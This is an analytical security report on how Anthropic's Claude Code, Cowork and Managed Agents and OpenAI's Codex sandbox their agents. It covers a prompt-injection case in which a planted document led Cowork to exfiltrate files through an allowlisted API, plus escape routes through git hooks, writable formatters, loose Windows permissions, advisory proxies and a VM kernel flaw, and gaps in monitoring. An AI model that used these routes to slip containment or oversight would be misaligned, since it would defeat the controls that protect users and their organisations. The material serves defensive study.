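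Anthropic does not say whether the employee had the sandbox on. With default settings, the sandbox would have been only a partial defence. A sandboxed command could have read the credentials, and in manual mode the first connection to the new server would have triggered a prompt that the employee might well have approved. An organisation that wants firmer protection needs to control the permitted sites itself, so that a deceived employee cannot add one.

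### Whether open code makes the boundary "auditable"

Anthropic argues that "the boundary is auditable" because the sandbox runtime, the code that builds Claude Code's restrictions, is open source. This is largely true for the runtime alone, since anyone can read how it turns a list of permitted folders into a Seatbelt policy or a set of Bubblewrap arguments, and which rules its proxy uses to allow or block connections.

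Outsiders have used this access. The software project Grida chose the runtime as a model for its own sandbox design, and its *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* refers to the particular release it audited. The flaw with empty lists of allowed domains, which an outside developer reported, has a public entry in Sonatype's *CVE 2025 66479*, so anyone who uses the runtime directly can check whether their copy has the fix.

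It is less clear whether the flaw exposed Claude Code's users. Their list of allowed domains also starts empty, which is the condition that triggered the flaw, but their exposure would depend on how Claude Code passed its settings to the runtime and which version of the runtime it included. Outsiders can't determine either from the runtime's code alone.

The runtime also differs from Claude Code in ways that could mislead a reader of the runtime's code. Grida notes that the release it audited has an early version of a Windows sandbox, yet Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on Windows. Used alone, the runtime allows writing only to a few folders of its own, while Claude Code adds the project folder. More importantly, the runtime can only restrict the commands that Claude Code gives it. It does not control whether the sandbox is on, whether the classifier approves a retry outside the sandbox,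 or what the built-in file tools can read.

An audit of the sandbox runtime also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic had published 45 versions in about six months by April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*. Anthropic still calls the runtime a beta research preview and warns that its configuration format may change.

Public code cannot show an individual user's settings, which Claude Code combines from the user, the project and sometimes an administrator. But users can view the combined settings in Claude Code's sandbox panel. Anthropic also provides a short test in which the user asks Claude to run commands that the sandbox should block. Claude has to run them because commands that the user types directly usually run outside the sandbox. The test raises the evidence for one user's sandbox to "testable", but only for the settings and restrictions that the user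 tries.

Anthropic's claim is strongest for people who start all of Claude Code through the runtime. They write the sandbox policy themselves, the code that enforces it is public, and the Claude Code process runs inside the sandbox and has no authority to lift the restrictions. But on Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch, so the list doesn't cover projects that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic also warns that a session may be able to change configuration files that take effect the next time the user starts Claude Code without the runtime, unless the user blocks those files too.

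## Claude.ai and Claude Cowork: a hosted container and a desktop virtual machine

Claude Code leaves much of its containment to the user, who has to turn the sandbox on and decide which exceptions to allow. Anthropic made different choices for claude.ai and Claude Cowork, whose users may never have read a shell command. In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code on the company's servers. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, used a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer when it came out in January 2026. Anthropic has since moved most of Cowork to its servers too, so the two designs have become more alike.

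### Claude.ai's temporary container

When Claude writes a program in claude.ai, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet, the program runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's filesystem lasts only for the session, and Claude cannot open folders on the user's computer. Anthropic calls the blast radius, or the damage the agent could do, minimal and accepts that this design also limits what Claude can do. The claim of minimal damage is truer of the user's computer than of the user's data, because claude.ai can also call connectors, which link Claude to outside services.

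The main danger is to Anthropic and its other customers. Many strangers run code on the same infrastructure, so a program that escaped its container might reach an internal service or another customer's session. Anthropic reports that its work before launch was mostly traditional security engineering, such as configuring networks and making internal services authenticate each other. It concentrated its reviews on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

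A user can test some of this by asking Claude to run commands that look for signs of gVisor, try to reach a blocked website, and check whether a file from one session appears in the next. A missing file shows that the file is not accessible from the new session, but not that Anthropic deleted it. Separation between customers is the most important protection in this design, but it is harder to test. An outsider would have to attack Anthropic's infrastructure or cooperate with another customer, and a failed attempt would rule out only the route they tried.

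### An outside look at Managed Agents

In April 2026 the security vendor Pluto Security made a more thorough attempt on a related product, Claude Managed Agents, which was then in public beta. The product lets businesses run long tasks in containers on Anthropic's servers. The researchers created an agent, allowed it to reach one outside host, and ran commands inside its sandbox.

The sandbox's filesystem had the signature of gVisor. Commands ran as root, the account with full rights, and seccomp was off. The researchers reasonably treat this as a design choice, since gVisor is the boundary and the account's rights inside it matter much less.

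All outbound web traffic had to go through a proxy that decrypted and inspected it. The researchers tried to avoid the proxy by removing its settings and by connecting directly to public addresses. They also tried a private address that programs on a cloud server can use to get information about that server. None of this worked. The container could not look up domain names on its own, and a firewall outside it dropped direct connections.

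The researchers had allowed the sandbox to connect to one host, but its network token listed seven. Anthropic had added the other six for its own operations, including a staging server, which developers normally use for testing. These six did not appear in the settings Anthropic's interface returned to the customer. They probably serve ordinary purposes such as error reporting, but a company that recorded its own list of permitted hosts as complete would have been wrong. Any program in the sandbox could also read the token, so a hijacked agent could learn where it could send data.

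By default, a new agent had all eight built-in tools, could use them without approval, and could reach the whole internet. Only tools from MCP servers required approval. Anthropic's documentation recommended limiting network access for serious use, but customers had to set this up themselves.

Pluto Security considers credential handling the platform's strongest security property. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how this design came about. At first, the harness and the credentials shared a container with the code Claude wrote, so a prompt injection could expose the credentials just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a separate proxy fetches the credential and makes the call, so the sandbox never receives the credential.

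This is a good design, but the evidence for it is weaker than the praise suggests. The researchers quote Anthropic for the central claim and don't describe a test where they stored a credential in the vault and searched for it from inside the sandbox. They did confirm that the agent could see anything a customer put in environment variables, mounted files or the system prompt.

Pluto Security also could not determine whether Anthropic ran a classifier on the agent's actions. It saw no sign of one, but a classifier on Anthropic's servers might leave none. The firm says it disclosed its findings to Anthropic and does not mention a reply. It has a commercial interest in finding gaps, although it judged the architecture favourably. Its report supports several claims at the "testable" grade, but only for one beta product in one month. Claude.ai also uses gVisor, but its network rules could be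 quite different.

### Cowork's virtual machine, step by step

Cowork's users need an agent that can open the files on their computers, which claude.ai's container rules out. But Anthropic did not expect an office worker to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that stayed on whatever the user clicked. In the original design, a session worked as follows:

1. The desktop app starts a virtual machine through the operating system's own hypervisor, which is Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Hyper-V on Windows.
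2. The VM boots its own Linux kernel, with its own filesystem and list of processes.
3. The app mounts the folder that the user has selected, which makes it appear inside the VM. It also mounts a folder of Claude's own settings.
4. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. The VM receives a token for that session only, with reduced rights, and revoking it leaves the user's own credentials intact.
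5. When a command inside the VM tries to use the network, a proxy checks the destination against an allowlist.

A mounted folder can be set to read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last mode would suit someone who wants Claude to add to a folder of invoices without deleting any. Anthropic's article does not explain whether this mode also prevents Claude from overwriting a file, which can ruin it too. Administrators can restrict which folders employees may mount.

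Outsiders could inspect this VM because it ran on the user's computer. Pluto Security analyzed the macOS version in March 2026 for *Inside Claude Cowork*. Its researchers opened the VM's disk image, unpacked the desktop app and read its logs. They found a separate Ubuntu Linux system in which each session had its own user account and a freshly formatted disk. Folders appeared there only after the user approved them.

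The researchers also found that the VM's central service ran as root with its hardening options off, and that the VM had no firewall rules of its own. Containment therefore depended mostly on the boundary around the VM. Anthropic describes the design similarly. Only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel and would still work if an agent gained root inside the VM. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

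Some of Cowork's features never ran in the VM. Claude can control the user's own Chrome browser, with the user's logged-in accounts, and can use the mouse, keyboard and screen through a feature called computer use. Pluto Security points out that Anthropic tells users that computer use happens outside the VM. Anthropic writes in its containment article that a compromised Claude can reach only the workspace folder until the user adds connectors. That statement is too narrow, because a user who turns on browser control also exposes the browser and its logged-in accounts.

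### Why the agent loop moved out of the VM

The agent loop is the part of the harness that calls the model and passes its requests to the right tool. Cowork's loop first ran inside the VM, so Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no main process outside the VM with the authority to let a command escape. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM.

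It also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. They had been hard to audit there, and VM updates tended to break them. Some had to run on the host anyway because they needed to connect to other programs on the computer, such as databases.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes the design as of June 2026. A later version, *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, adds the cloud design that is now the default.

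| Part of Cowork | Original design | Later local design | Cloud design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the VM | On the user's computer | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and Claude's code | In the VM | In the VM | In the same sandbox |
| Access to the user's folders | Folders mounted in the VM | File tools on the user's computer, and folders mounted in the VM | Through the desktop app |
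| Local MCP servers | In the VM, where possible | On the user's computer | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |

Anthropic claims that moving the loop had "minimal security impact" because the VM still controls which files and network connections are available to any code the agent runs. The conclusion follows for that code. If the VM fails, Cowork's shell commands return an error until it recovers, which is safer than how Claude Code handles a failed sandbox by default.

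But according to Anthropic, reading and writing files in connected folders and fetching web pages moved to the host along with the loop, and now run under what it calls "an application-layer permission system". If a prompt injection causes Claude to request a file outside the connected folders, Anthropic's permission code has to block the request, whereas in the original design the file was not visible to the loop at all. A bug in that code could expose any file that the user can open.

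Anthropic's stated reason covers only code execution, so it does not show that the whole change had little effect. The claim could still be true, because controlling Claude's requests does not give an attacker control of the program that checks them, and that program may be well built. But Anthropic has not published any tests of the program or a count of the flaws found in it.

Moving local MCP servers from the VM to the host weakened containment. A malicious server could previously reach only what the VM could reach, but now it has the same access as any other program the user installs. Anthropic accepts this and leaves the choice of servers to administrators, who can disable local servers on the computers they manage. That is reasonable for a company with a security team, but home users have no administrator to make the choice.

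### From the user's computer to Anthropic's servers

In July 2026 Anthropic began running Cowork sessions in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported at the time that users could still run them locally. Since 6 October, new tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run only in the cloud, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Existing desktop installations at companies can still use the desktop VM.

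The reasons were mainly practical. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation from Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, that users disliked the disk space and battery power the VM used, and that their work stopped when they closed their laptops.

Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach a customer's private network. All its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, so code inside cannot change the proxy's rules. For organisations on the Enterprise plan, network access is off by default. When Claude needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it, but only from connected folders and only while the app is open.

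A cloud sandbox protects the user's computer better than a local VM does, because code that breaks out ends up on Anthropic's infrastructure. But the contents of any local file that Claude opens go to Anthropic's servers. Outsiders can also inspect less of the design. They could unpack the local VM and examine its disk, but they can only probe the cloud sandbox from inside a session and can no longer see the proxy's rules.

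Anthropic advises people who want new tasks to run only on their own computers to use Claude Code in the desktop app. This advice is odd because Anthropic holds that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent, yet it designed Claude Code for developers and leaves the tool's sandbox off by default.

### The data that left through a permitted domain

The VM did not prevent what Anthropic calls its most consequential incident. Willison (2026) wrote about it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* on 14 January, when Cowork was days old, and credited the security company Prompt Armor with discovering it.

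Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because the product cannot work without it. Prompt Armor showed that a malicious document in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions to send other files out through that API. Claude followed the instructions, and the files arrived in an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy let the traffic pass because its destination was on the allowlist, so the attack worked without breaking out of the VM and with every component working as designed.

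Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as granting access to every function the destination offers. For example, an interface for querying a model may also store files. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how strict an allowlist is, because a single entry can be enough for a leak.

To fix this, Anthropic added another proxy, which intercepts traffic to its API and accepts only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so a hijacked agent's request fails if it uses somebody else's credentials. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

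The proxy's location matters because an agent with root inside the VM might be able to interfere with a proxy running there. Pluto Security says the proxy runs on the host, but it cites a log from a service inside the VM and certificates named after that service. This evidence seems to fit better with Anthropic's account, which puts the proxy inside the VM. In cloud sessions the proxy is outside the sandbox, so the question does not arise.

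The fix was also narrow. In March the researchers found that the proxy decrypted only traffic to Anthropic's API. Connections to GitHub and two public software package libraries stayed encrypted, and the proxy checked only their destination. So the same kind of leak was still possible in principle through any permitted site that accepts data from an attacker's account. Anthropic's API was also one of the six hosts the company had added to the Managed Agents allowlist. The proxy there inspects all traffic, but Pluto Security does not report testing whether it rejects other people's credentials.

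Anthropic describes this vulnerability under the heading "Risk we missed". On 16 January, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, described it as an existing, unfixed bug in Claude that also affected Cowork. If that is right, someone had identified the problem before Cowork's release, and Anthropic's account omits an important part of what went wrong. Apostol also reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the VM.

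### What a company's security team can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack and can often stop a suspicious program. Cowork's VM appears to this software as a single hypervisor process. The software cannot monitor commands inside the VM because they run on a different kernel, which it cannot access. Anthropic told security teams who asked about this that the isolation that contains Claude also blocks their monitoring.

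As a remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A log can help a team reconstruct a leak only after the data has gone. TrueFoundry's *Claude Cowork security risks* adds that the export contains only metadata by default, such as tool names, approvals and costs. An investigator could therefore see that Claude ran a command, but not what the command was.

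Anthropic notes that if a prompt injection has steered the agent into leaking data, even a complete log shows only a successful, authorised call. The log also comes from the product under investigation, whereas EDR software gives a company a separate record.

In June, Anthropic told administrators that its audit logs and its Compliance API, which organisations use to collect records, did not include Cowork activity. Since 26 August, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full session transcripts through the Compliance API, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), but the audit logs still exclude Cowork activity.

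The changes in architecture also affected how visible the agent's actions are. When Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host, an ordinary process began handling file access and web fetches, and EDR software can presumably observe it. Local sessions also left detailed transcripts on the user's disk. Pluto Security found these very useful for reconstructing what the agent had done, but any program on the computer could read them, and some remained after the user deleted the session. In cloud sessions, the commands run on Anthropic's servers, where the user's EDR software cannot observe them.

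Since May 2026, Managed Agents customers have also been able to host the sandboxes themselves, so that the agent's tools run on infrastructure the customer already monitors. The agent loop stayed with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents*. In November, Anthropic went further with a private beta for running agents in a customer's own cloud or on its own premises (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). Self-hosting suits a company that depends on live monitoring better than a log that arrives later.

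### Whether the standard components held

Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components, because the ones it built itself had flaws. It found hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, which have survived years of attacks, dependable in its products.

The flaws in Claude Code's startup were in Anthropic's own code, as was the mishandled empty allowlist in its sandbox runtime. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes another flaw in Anthropic's code. Some versions of the desktop app checked that the VM's disk image was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. Even a hypervisor with no flaws could therefore start a VM that a malicious program on the same computer had changed.

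The allowlist incident, Anthropic's main example, fits this lesson less well. Anthropic's custom proxy enforced the list correctly. A mature commercial proxy that filtered by domain would have let the same traffic through, because the mistake was in choosing what to permit. Anthropic's other lesson, that permitting a destination grants access to everything available there, explains this failure much better than the software's age does. The fix was more custom work, although Pluto Security found that Anthropic had built it on an existing open-source library.

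A later finding complicates the claim about standard components. In July, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that researchers had combined a Linux kernel flaw with a shared folder to reach files across a Mac. Anthropic had written in May that nothing on the host was visible except the mounted folders, but this was evidently true only while the agent lacked root inside the VM. The flaw was in a standard component, but the researchers could reach so many files because of what Anthropic had chosen to share with the VM.

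The record also contains too little data to compare failure rates. Anthropic describes a handful of incidents and doesn't say how much testing each component received. It concentrated its own reviews on the custom parts, so it would be expected to find more flaws there. Some custom parts have done well, including the network controls in Managed Agents, which withstood every bypass attempt that Pluto Security reported.

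The advice to prefer mature components is still sound, but each developer has to configure them in its own way. The choices Anthropic and its customers made about what to mount and what to permit have mattered at least as much as the quality of the underlying isolation.

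## OpenAI's Codex: the Windows sandbox and the company's own settings

Codex comes in a hosted version, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and a local version, which runs on the programmer's own computer. Unlike Claude Code, local Codex starts with its sandbox on. In May 2026 OpenAI published two detailed articles about Codex, one on how the company built a sandbox for Windows and one on the settings it applies to its own employees.

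### The hosted agent's offline phase

When OpenAI launched hosted Codex in May 2025, the company relied heavily on cutting off the agent's internet access. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), each agent ran in its own temporary container with "no internet access while the agent is in control". The container was online only during a setup phase, when it copied the user's code and installed the packages the project needed. The agent could not open files on the user's computer.

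OpenAI counted the network limit as a defence against several risks. A malicious user could not use the agent to attack other systems, and a careless agent could not flood a server with requests or delete a remote database. The agent also could not read malicious web pages, and if a file in the project hijacked it, it could not send the code elsewhere. OpenAI had also trained the model to ignore prompt injections, which it did in 98% of test cases. But some of those tests were mild, such as an instruction to print a fixed phrase, so the network limit was probably the more dependable protection.

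The system card's statement went out of date after 18 days, on 3 June 2025, when OpenAI let users turn on internet access for the hosted agent. Willison (2025) noted the change at the time in *Codex agent internet access*. Because access stayed off by default but users could now enable it, the system card describes the product at launch and can't be used to determine what a particular customer's agent can reach today.

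Hosted Codex still has the two phases. Setup has full internet access, and the agent then works offline unless the customer has changed this. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, any secrets the customer has configured are available only during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package that runs its own code during installation could still read them and send them out over the open network. Business and Enterprise users of the same environment share its cached setup, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so one bad installation could also affect colleagues.

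Customers who turn on internet access for the agent can restrict it to an allowlist. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises allowing only the domains and types of request that the work needs. OpenAI also offers a ready-made list for common software packages. PromptArmor, the security company that discovered the Cowork leak, warns in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that this list includes several destinations through which data could leave, and that researchers have demonstrated leaks of this kind that still work.

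A customer can test the offline default by having the agent request an outside website. It is much harder to check how well OpenAI separates one customer from another. OpenAI describes the hosted environments as "isolated OpenAI-managed containers", which leaves open whether they share a kernel.

### What local Codex permits by default

On a programmer's own computer, sandboxed commands can write to the workspace and temporary folders and read most other files, but they have no network access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on files outside the project, so limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI accepts that commands may therefore be able to read files containing access keys, a weakness Claude Code shares.

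Parts of the workspace are read-only, including .git, where the version-control program Git keeps its data, and .codex, which holds Codex's settings. The .git folder can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically. An agent that could edit a hook could add a command for Git to run later, outside the sandbox.

This does not close every such route. OpenAI's example is a code formatter installed inside the project, in a folder that Git usually ignores. The agent can change the formatter, and if the user's editor runs it whenever a file is saved, the changed code runs with the user's full rights. OpenAI relies on the model's training to prevent this. The admission is useful because readers might otherwise assume that, since Codex can write only to the workspace, any damage would stay there.

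"Network off" applies only to the commands that Codex runs. Codex can still search the web, though by default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages, which reduces exposure to malicious pages but doesn't remove it. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, connectors, MCP servers, browser control and computer use have separate controls. If a user turns on network access for commands, those commands can connect to anything unless the user also turns on Codex's proxy, which can restrict traffic to listed domains but is off by default under the standard sandbox settings.

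Codex does not run a command if it cannot enforce the policy the user has selected, whereas Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if its sandbox cannot start. Codex also lets users run a program of their choice in its sandbox without involving the model. They can use a program that tries to write outside the workspace or contact a server, and see whether the sandbox stops it. The default limits are therefore "testable" on each user's machine, and more directly than in Claude Code.

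### Why Windows needed its own design

Codex could build on Seatbelt on macOS and on Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, but Windows offered nothing equally suitable. When the engineer David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex run without restrictions. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected three existing Windows tools.

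AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for applications, sets a real boundary, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance. Codex runs whatever a programming task requires, including command shells, Git, Python and build tools, so it can't list all of their needs beforehand.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Wiesen considers its isolation much stronger, but Codex has to work on the user's actual project with the tools already installed on the user's computer. Using Windows Sandbox would require a way to connect the virtual machine to that project and those tools, and it isn't available on the Home edition of Windows.

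Integrity labels looked more promising, but using them would have left the programmer's source code less protected. Windows labels files and processes as low, medium or high integrity, and a process cannot write to a file with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run Codex's commands at low integrity and relabelled the workspace to match, but every other low-integrity process on the computer could then have written to the workspace too.

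These reasons mostly concern compatibility, and only the third tool would have made the user's files less safe. OpenAI gave up the stronger isolation of a virtual machine so that Codex could use the programmer's existing setup. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork, whose users have less need for their own tools.

### A prototype with "advisory" network limits

OpenAI's first working version did not require an administrator's permission. It used Windows security identifiers, or SIDs, to limit where commands could write. Windows gives each user and group a SID, and each file has a list of which SIDs may read or change it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real person. Codex created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to change files in the workspace.

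Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. A token records whose rights a process has, and a write-restricted one adds a second check whenever the process tries to change something. OpenAI could therefore block a command from writing in most places while still letting it read.

Restricting network access was harder, because Windows Firewall generally requires an administrator to add rules. Codex instead changed the settings that common tools read before they connect. It set their proxy to an address where nothing was listening and put dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones. Git and package installers would then fail, and the user could decide whether to allow the connection.

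Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program that ignored the settings could still connect. Some harmless programs would do so by accident, and the design was never meant to withstand hostile code. A test with ordinary tools could easily have suggested that the network was off, since Git and a package installer would have failed, but a program with its own networking code could still have sent data out.

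It is unclear whether the early version used AppContainer. OpenAI's *Sandboxing* describes an experimental Windows sandbox with the same kind of network limits, whose token derives from an AppContainer profile. But Wiesen writes that OpenAI rejected AppContainer before the first prototype. The experimental version may have used part of AppContainer, or the documentation may have been imprecise.

### Two new Windows users and a command runner

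Windows could not limit a firewall rule to the sandboxed commands. Because the commands ran as the real user, a rule for that user would have blocked the person's other programs too. A rule for a program such as Python would have blocked it everywhere, not just in the sandbox. Windows also does not let a rule match the extra SID that set the sandboxed commands apart.

OpenAI therefore gave up on avoiding the administrator prompt and created two local Windows users for Codex, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from the offline user and don't apply to the online one. A command that should have no network access runs as the offline user, so the firewall blocks its traffic even if the program ignores proxy settings.

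The redesign has four parts:

1. The main Codex program runs as the real user, without administrator rights, and manages the conversation with the model.
2. A setup program, which does need an administrator's approval, creates the two users and the firewall rules. It encrypts the new users' passwords and stores them where those users cannot read them.
3. A command runner starts as one of the sandbox users and creates the write-restricted token.
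4. The runner starts the requested command with that token. Any programs that the command starts remain inside the same boundary.

The main program could prepare a restricted token for the sandbox user, but Windows did not let it reliably start a command with that token while running as the real user. OpenAI therefore needed the command runner, a small program that starts as the sandbox user and then runs the command with the restricted token.

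The main Codex program runs outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's does, so it can start a command with the user's full rights if an approval or a rule permits it. The firewall restricts only commands that run inside the sandbox.

### Two checks for every write

Under a write-restricted token, a write succeeds only if it passes both of these checks:

- The user who owns the token has permission to write to the file.
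- At least one SID on the token's restricted list also has permission. Codex puts three on the list: Everyone, the current login session and sandbox-write.

The table applies the rule to the prototype, in which the token belongs to the real user.

| File | Can the user write to it? | Can a SID on the restricted list write to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source file in the workspace | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write has permission | Allowed |
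| File in the workspace's .git folder | Yes | No, Codex has explicitly denied sandbox-write | Denied |
| Document elsewhere in the user's profile | Yes | Normally no, since none of the three has permission | Normally denied |

In the redesign, the token belongs to a sandbox user, which changes the first check. Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, reports that this user has no write access by default and that Codex grants it access to the workspace. Writing to a source file in the workspace therefore still passes both checks, while writing to a document elsewhere normally fails both. This protects slightly better against mistaken permissions. If another program accidentally gave the login session permission to change a private document, the sandbox user would usually still fail the first check. The explicit denial still protects the .git folder.

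The second check applies only to writes, so read access depends on the token's owner alone. This was a problem for the redesign because Windows users cannot normally read one another's profile folders, and OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to be able to read whatever the real user can. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox users read access to the real user's profile and to common system folders.

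OpenAI later made an exception that Wiesen's article leaves out. In February 2026, it stopped Codex from granting the sandbox users access to the folder with the user's SSH keys and a few other folders, according to an entry in OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2026), from a copy of the public code repository. OpenAI said it did this because the SSH program reports a problem when another user can read the keys. The change presumably also makes the keys harder for a hijacked command to steal. The repository is the better source here, because someone who read only the article would overestimate what the sandbox users can read.

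### What "Everyone" on the restricted list implies

A reader can find a weakness in this design from the article alone. A write passes the second check if any SID on the list has permission, and Everyone is on the list. If Windows lets Everyone write to a folder, writes there pass the second check even though Codex never gave sandbox-write any permission. They will normally pass the first check too, because Everyone includes both the real user and the sandbox users, so the sandbox should be unable to protect such a folder, wherever it is on the computer.

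OpenAI's documentation confirms that the sandbox can't fully protect folders that Everyone can write to. *Sandboxing* describes this as the experimental version's main limitation, which also covers creating and deleting files. The redesign kept the same restricted list, so the limitation remained. According to *Windows*, Codex may warn users that Everyone can write to some of their folders, and such permissions are "too broad for the sandbox to fully protect them". OpenAI leaves users or their IT departments to fix this by removing Everyone's write access.

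Wiesen names four drawbacks of the prototype but does not mention this weakness, and he does not explain why Everyone is on the list. It is probably there because some ordinary programs fail if they cannot write to the parts of Windows that are open to all users. How much the weakness matters depends on the computer, since important files in a folder with such loose permissions would be exposed to other local users anyway.

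In its code repository, OpenAI was more open about the sandbox's failures than in its articles. *Windows Sandbox Security Details* (November 2025), a file in the repository, reports that the early sandbox passed 37 of its 41 tests. Two of the failures let a command make a write that the sandbox should have blocked, and a third let a command open a web page through a program outside the sandbox. The fourth failed test could not show whether a protection worked. OpenAI named the test script and asked outsiders to help fix the problems. These results are unusually specific for a developer describing its own product, but they cannot be assumed to hold for the redesigned sandbox.

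OpenAI published the Windows sandbox's code along with the Codex app for Windows in March 2026, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads* reported. Outsiders can therefore inspect the whole design, though their findings may soon be out of date. For example, in November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that used Landlock to control file access. OpenAI has since switched to Bubblewrap and keeps Landlock only as a fallback.

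### The weaker mode and Microsoft's alternative

OpenAI calls the redesign "elevated" and still uses the prototype's approach in an "unelevated" mode, for computers where the setup program cannot finish. Setup can fail if the user declines the administrator prompt, or if a company's policy prevents Codex from creating users or changing the firewall. Codex may switch to the weaker mode by itself, and the network limits then depend on the same kind of settings that Wiesen called advisory.

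Strictly managed company laptops are the most likely to block the setup that the stronger sandbox needs, so some of the organisations that care most about security may end up with the weaker, unelevated mode. OpenAI states in its documentation, in general terms, that the Windows sandbox prevents network access without the user's approval. This overstates the protection in unelevated mode, so Windows users need to know which mode is running to judge how well network access is blocked.

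Windows has also changed since Wiesen wrote. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let a developer set an agent's limits and have Windows enforce them. OpenAI was one of Microsoft's partners, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) quotes Wiesen supporting the project. MXC became generally available on 7 October, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. MXC's lightest option builds on AppContainer, which OpenAI had found too narrow.

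In September, OpenAI added MXC to Codex as an optional sandbox with more support from the operating system. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), which reproduces a Codex developer's notes on his code changes, shows that the setting to prefer MXC is off by default. If a user explicitly selects MXC and the computer does not support it, commands fail instead of running in another sandbox. This is stricter than the switch to unelevated mode. But when Codex manages commands' network access, MXC cannot stop them from connecting to other programs on the same computer, so Codex allows these connections by default under MXC. It blocks them by default elsewhere.

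### The settings OpenAI uses for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes parts of the configuration that the company's own employees use. The article, dated 8 May, is mostly a guide for companies' security teams. It shows the settings in enough detail for readers to copy them but includes almost no results.

| Control | What OpenAI shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
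| Sandbox modes | Employees can use the read-only or workspace mode, but not full access | How often the sandbox blocks a command |
| Network | Some domains are allowed, some are blocked and unfamiliar ones need approval; web search uses the index | The full list, and how often Codex blocks or asks |
| Commands outside the sandbox | Rules for viewing GitHub pull requests and inspecting Kubernetes systems | The other rules, and any harm from a permitted command |
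| Approvals | Automatic review of requests to cross the boundary | Wrong decisions in daily use |
| Credentials | Codex's login details are in the operating system's keyring, and employees must use the company's ChatGPT workspace | Protection for other keys on the computer |
| Logs | Prompts, approvals, tool results and network decisions | What the logs have revealed |

OpenAI's stated principle is that Codex should work "inside a bounded environment", but some of the settings are looser than that suggests. The configuration adds each employee's whole development folder to the places where commands can write, so an agent fixing one project could change the source code of all the others. Codex's documentation says it protects a .git folder directly inside a writable location. The .git folders of projects further down might therefore not be read-only, and OpenAI does not explain whether it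 protects them in some other way.

The published network rules automatically allow Microsoft's login site and every address under openai.com. These are surely only examples, since two entries would hardly be enough for a software company, but the openai.com entry is broad. The Claude Cowork leak went through a similar permitted destination, Anthropic's own API. OpenAI would face a similar problem if any service under its domain accepted data for an attacker's account, and the article does not mention a check on whose account a request uses.

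OpenAI's rules also let the agent run some commands outside the sandbox. These commands can fairly be called "read-only" because they don't change the systems they query, but that doesn't limit what the agent can learn from those systems. Viewing a pull request on GitHub, for example, gives the agent text that a stranger may have written. For Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, OpenAI's rule permits any command that begins with a request to list or describe what is there. The results can include stored credentials, depending on the employee's permissions.

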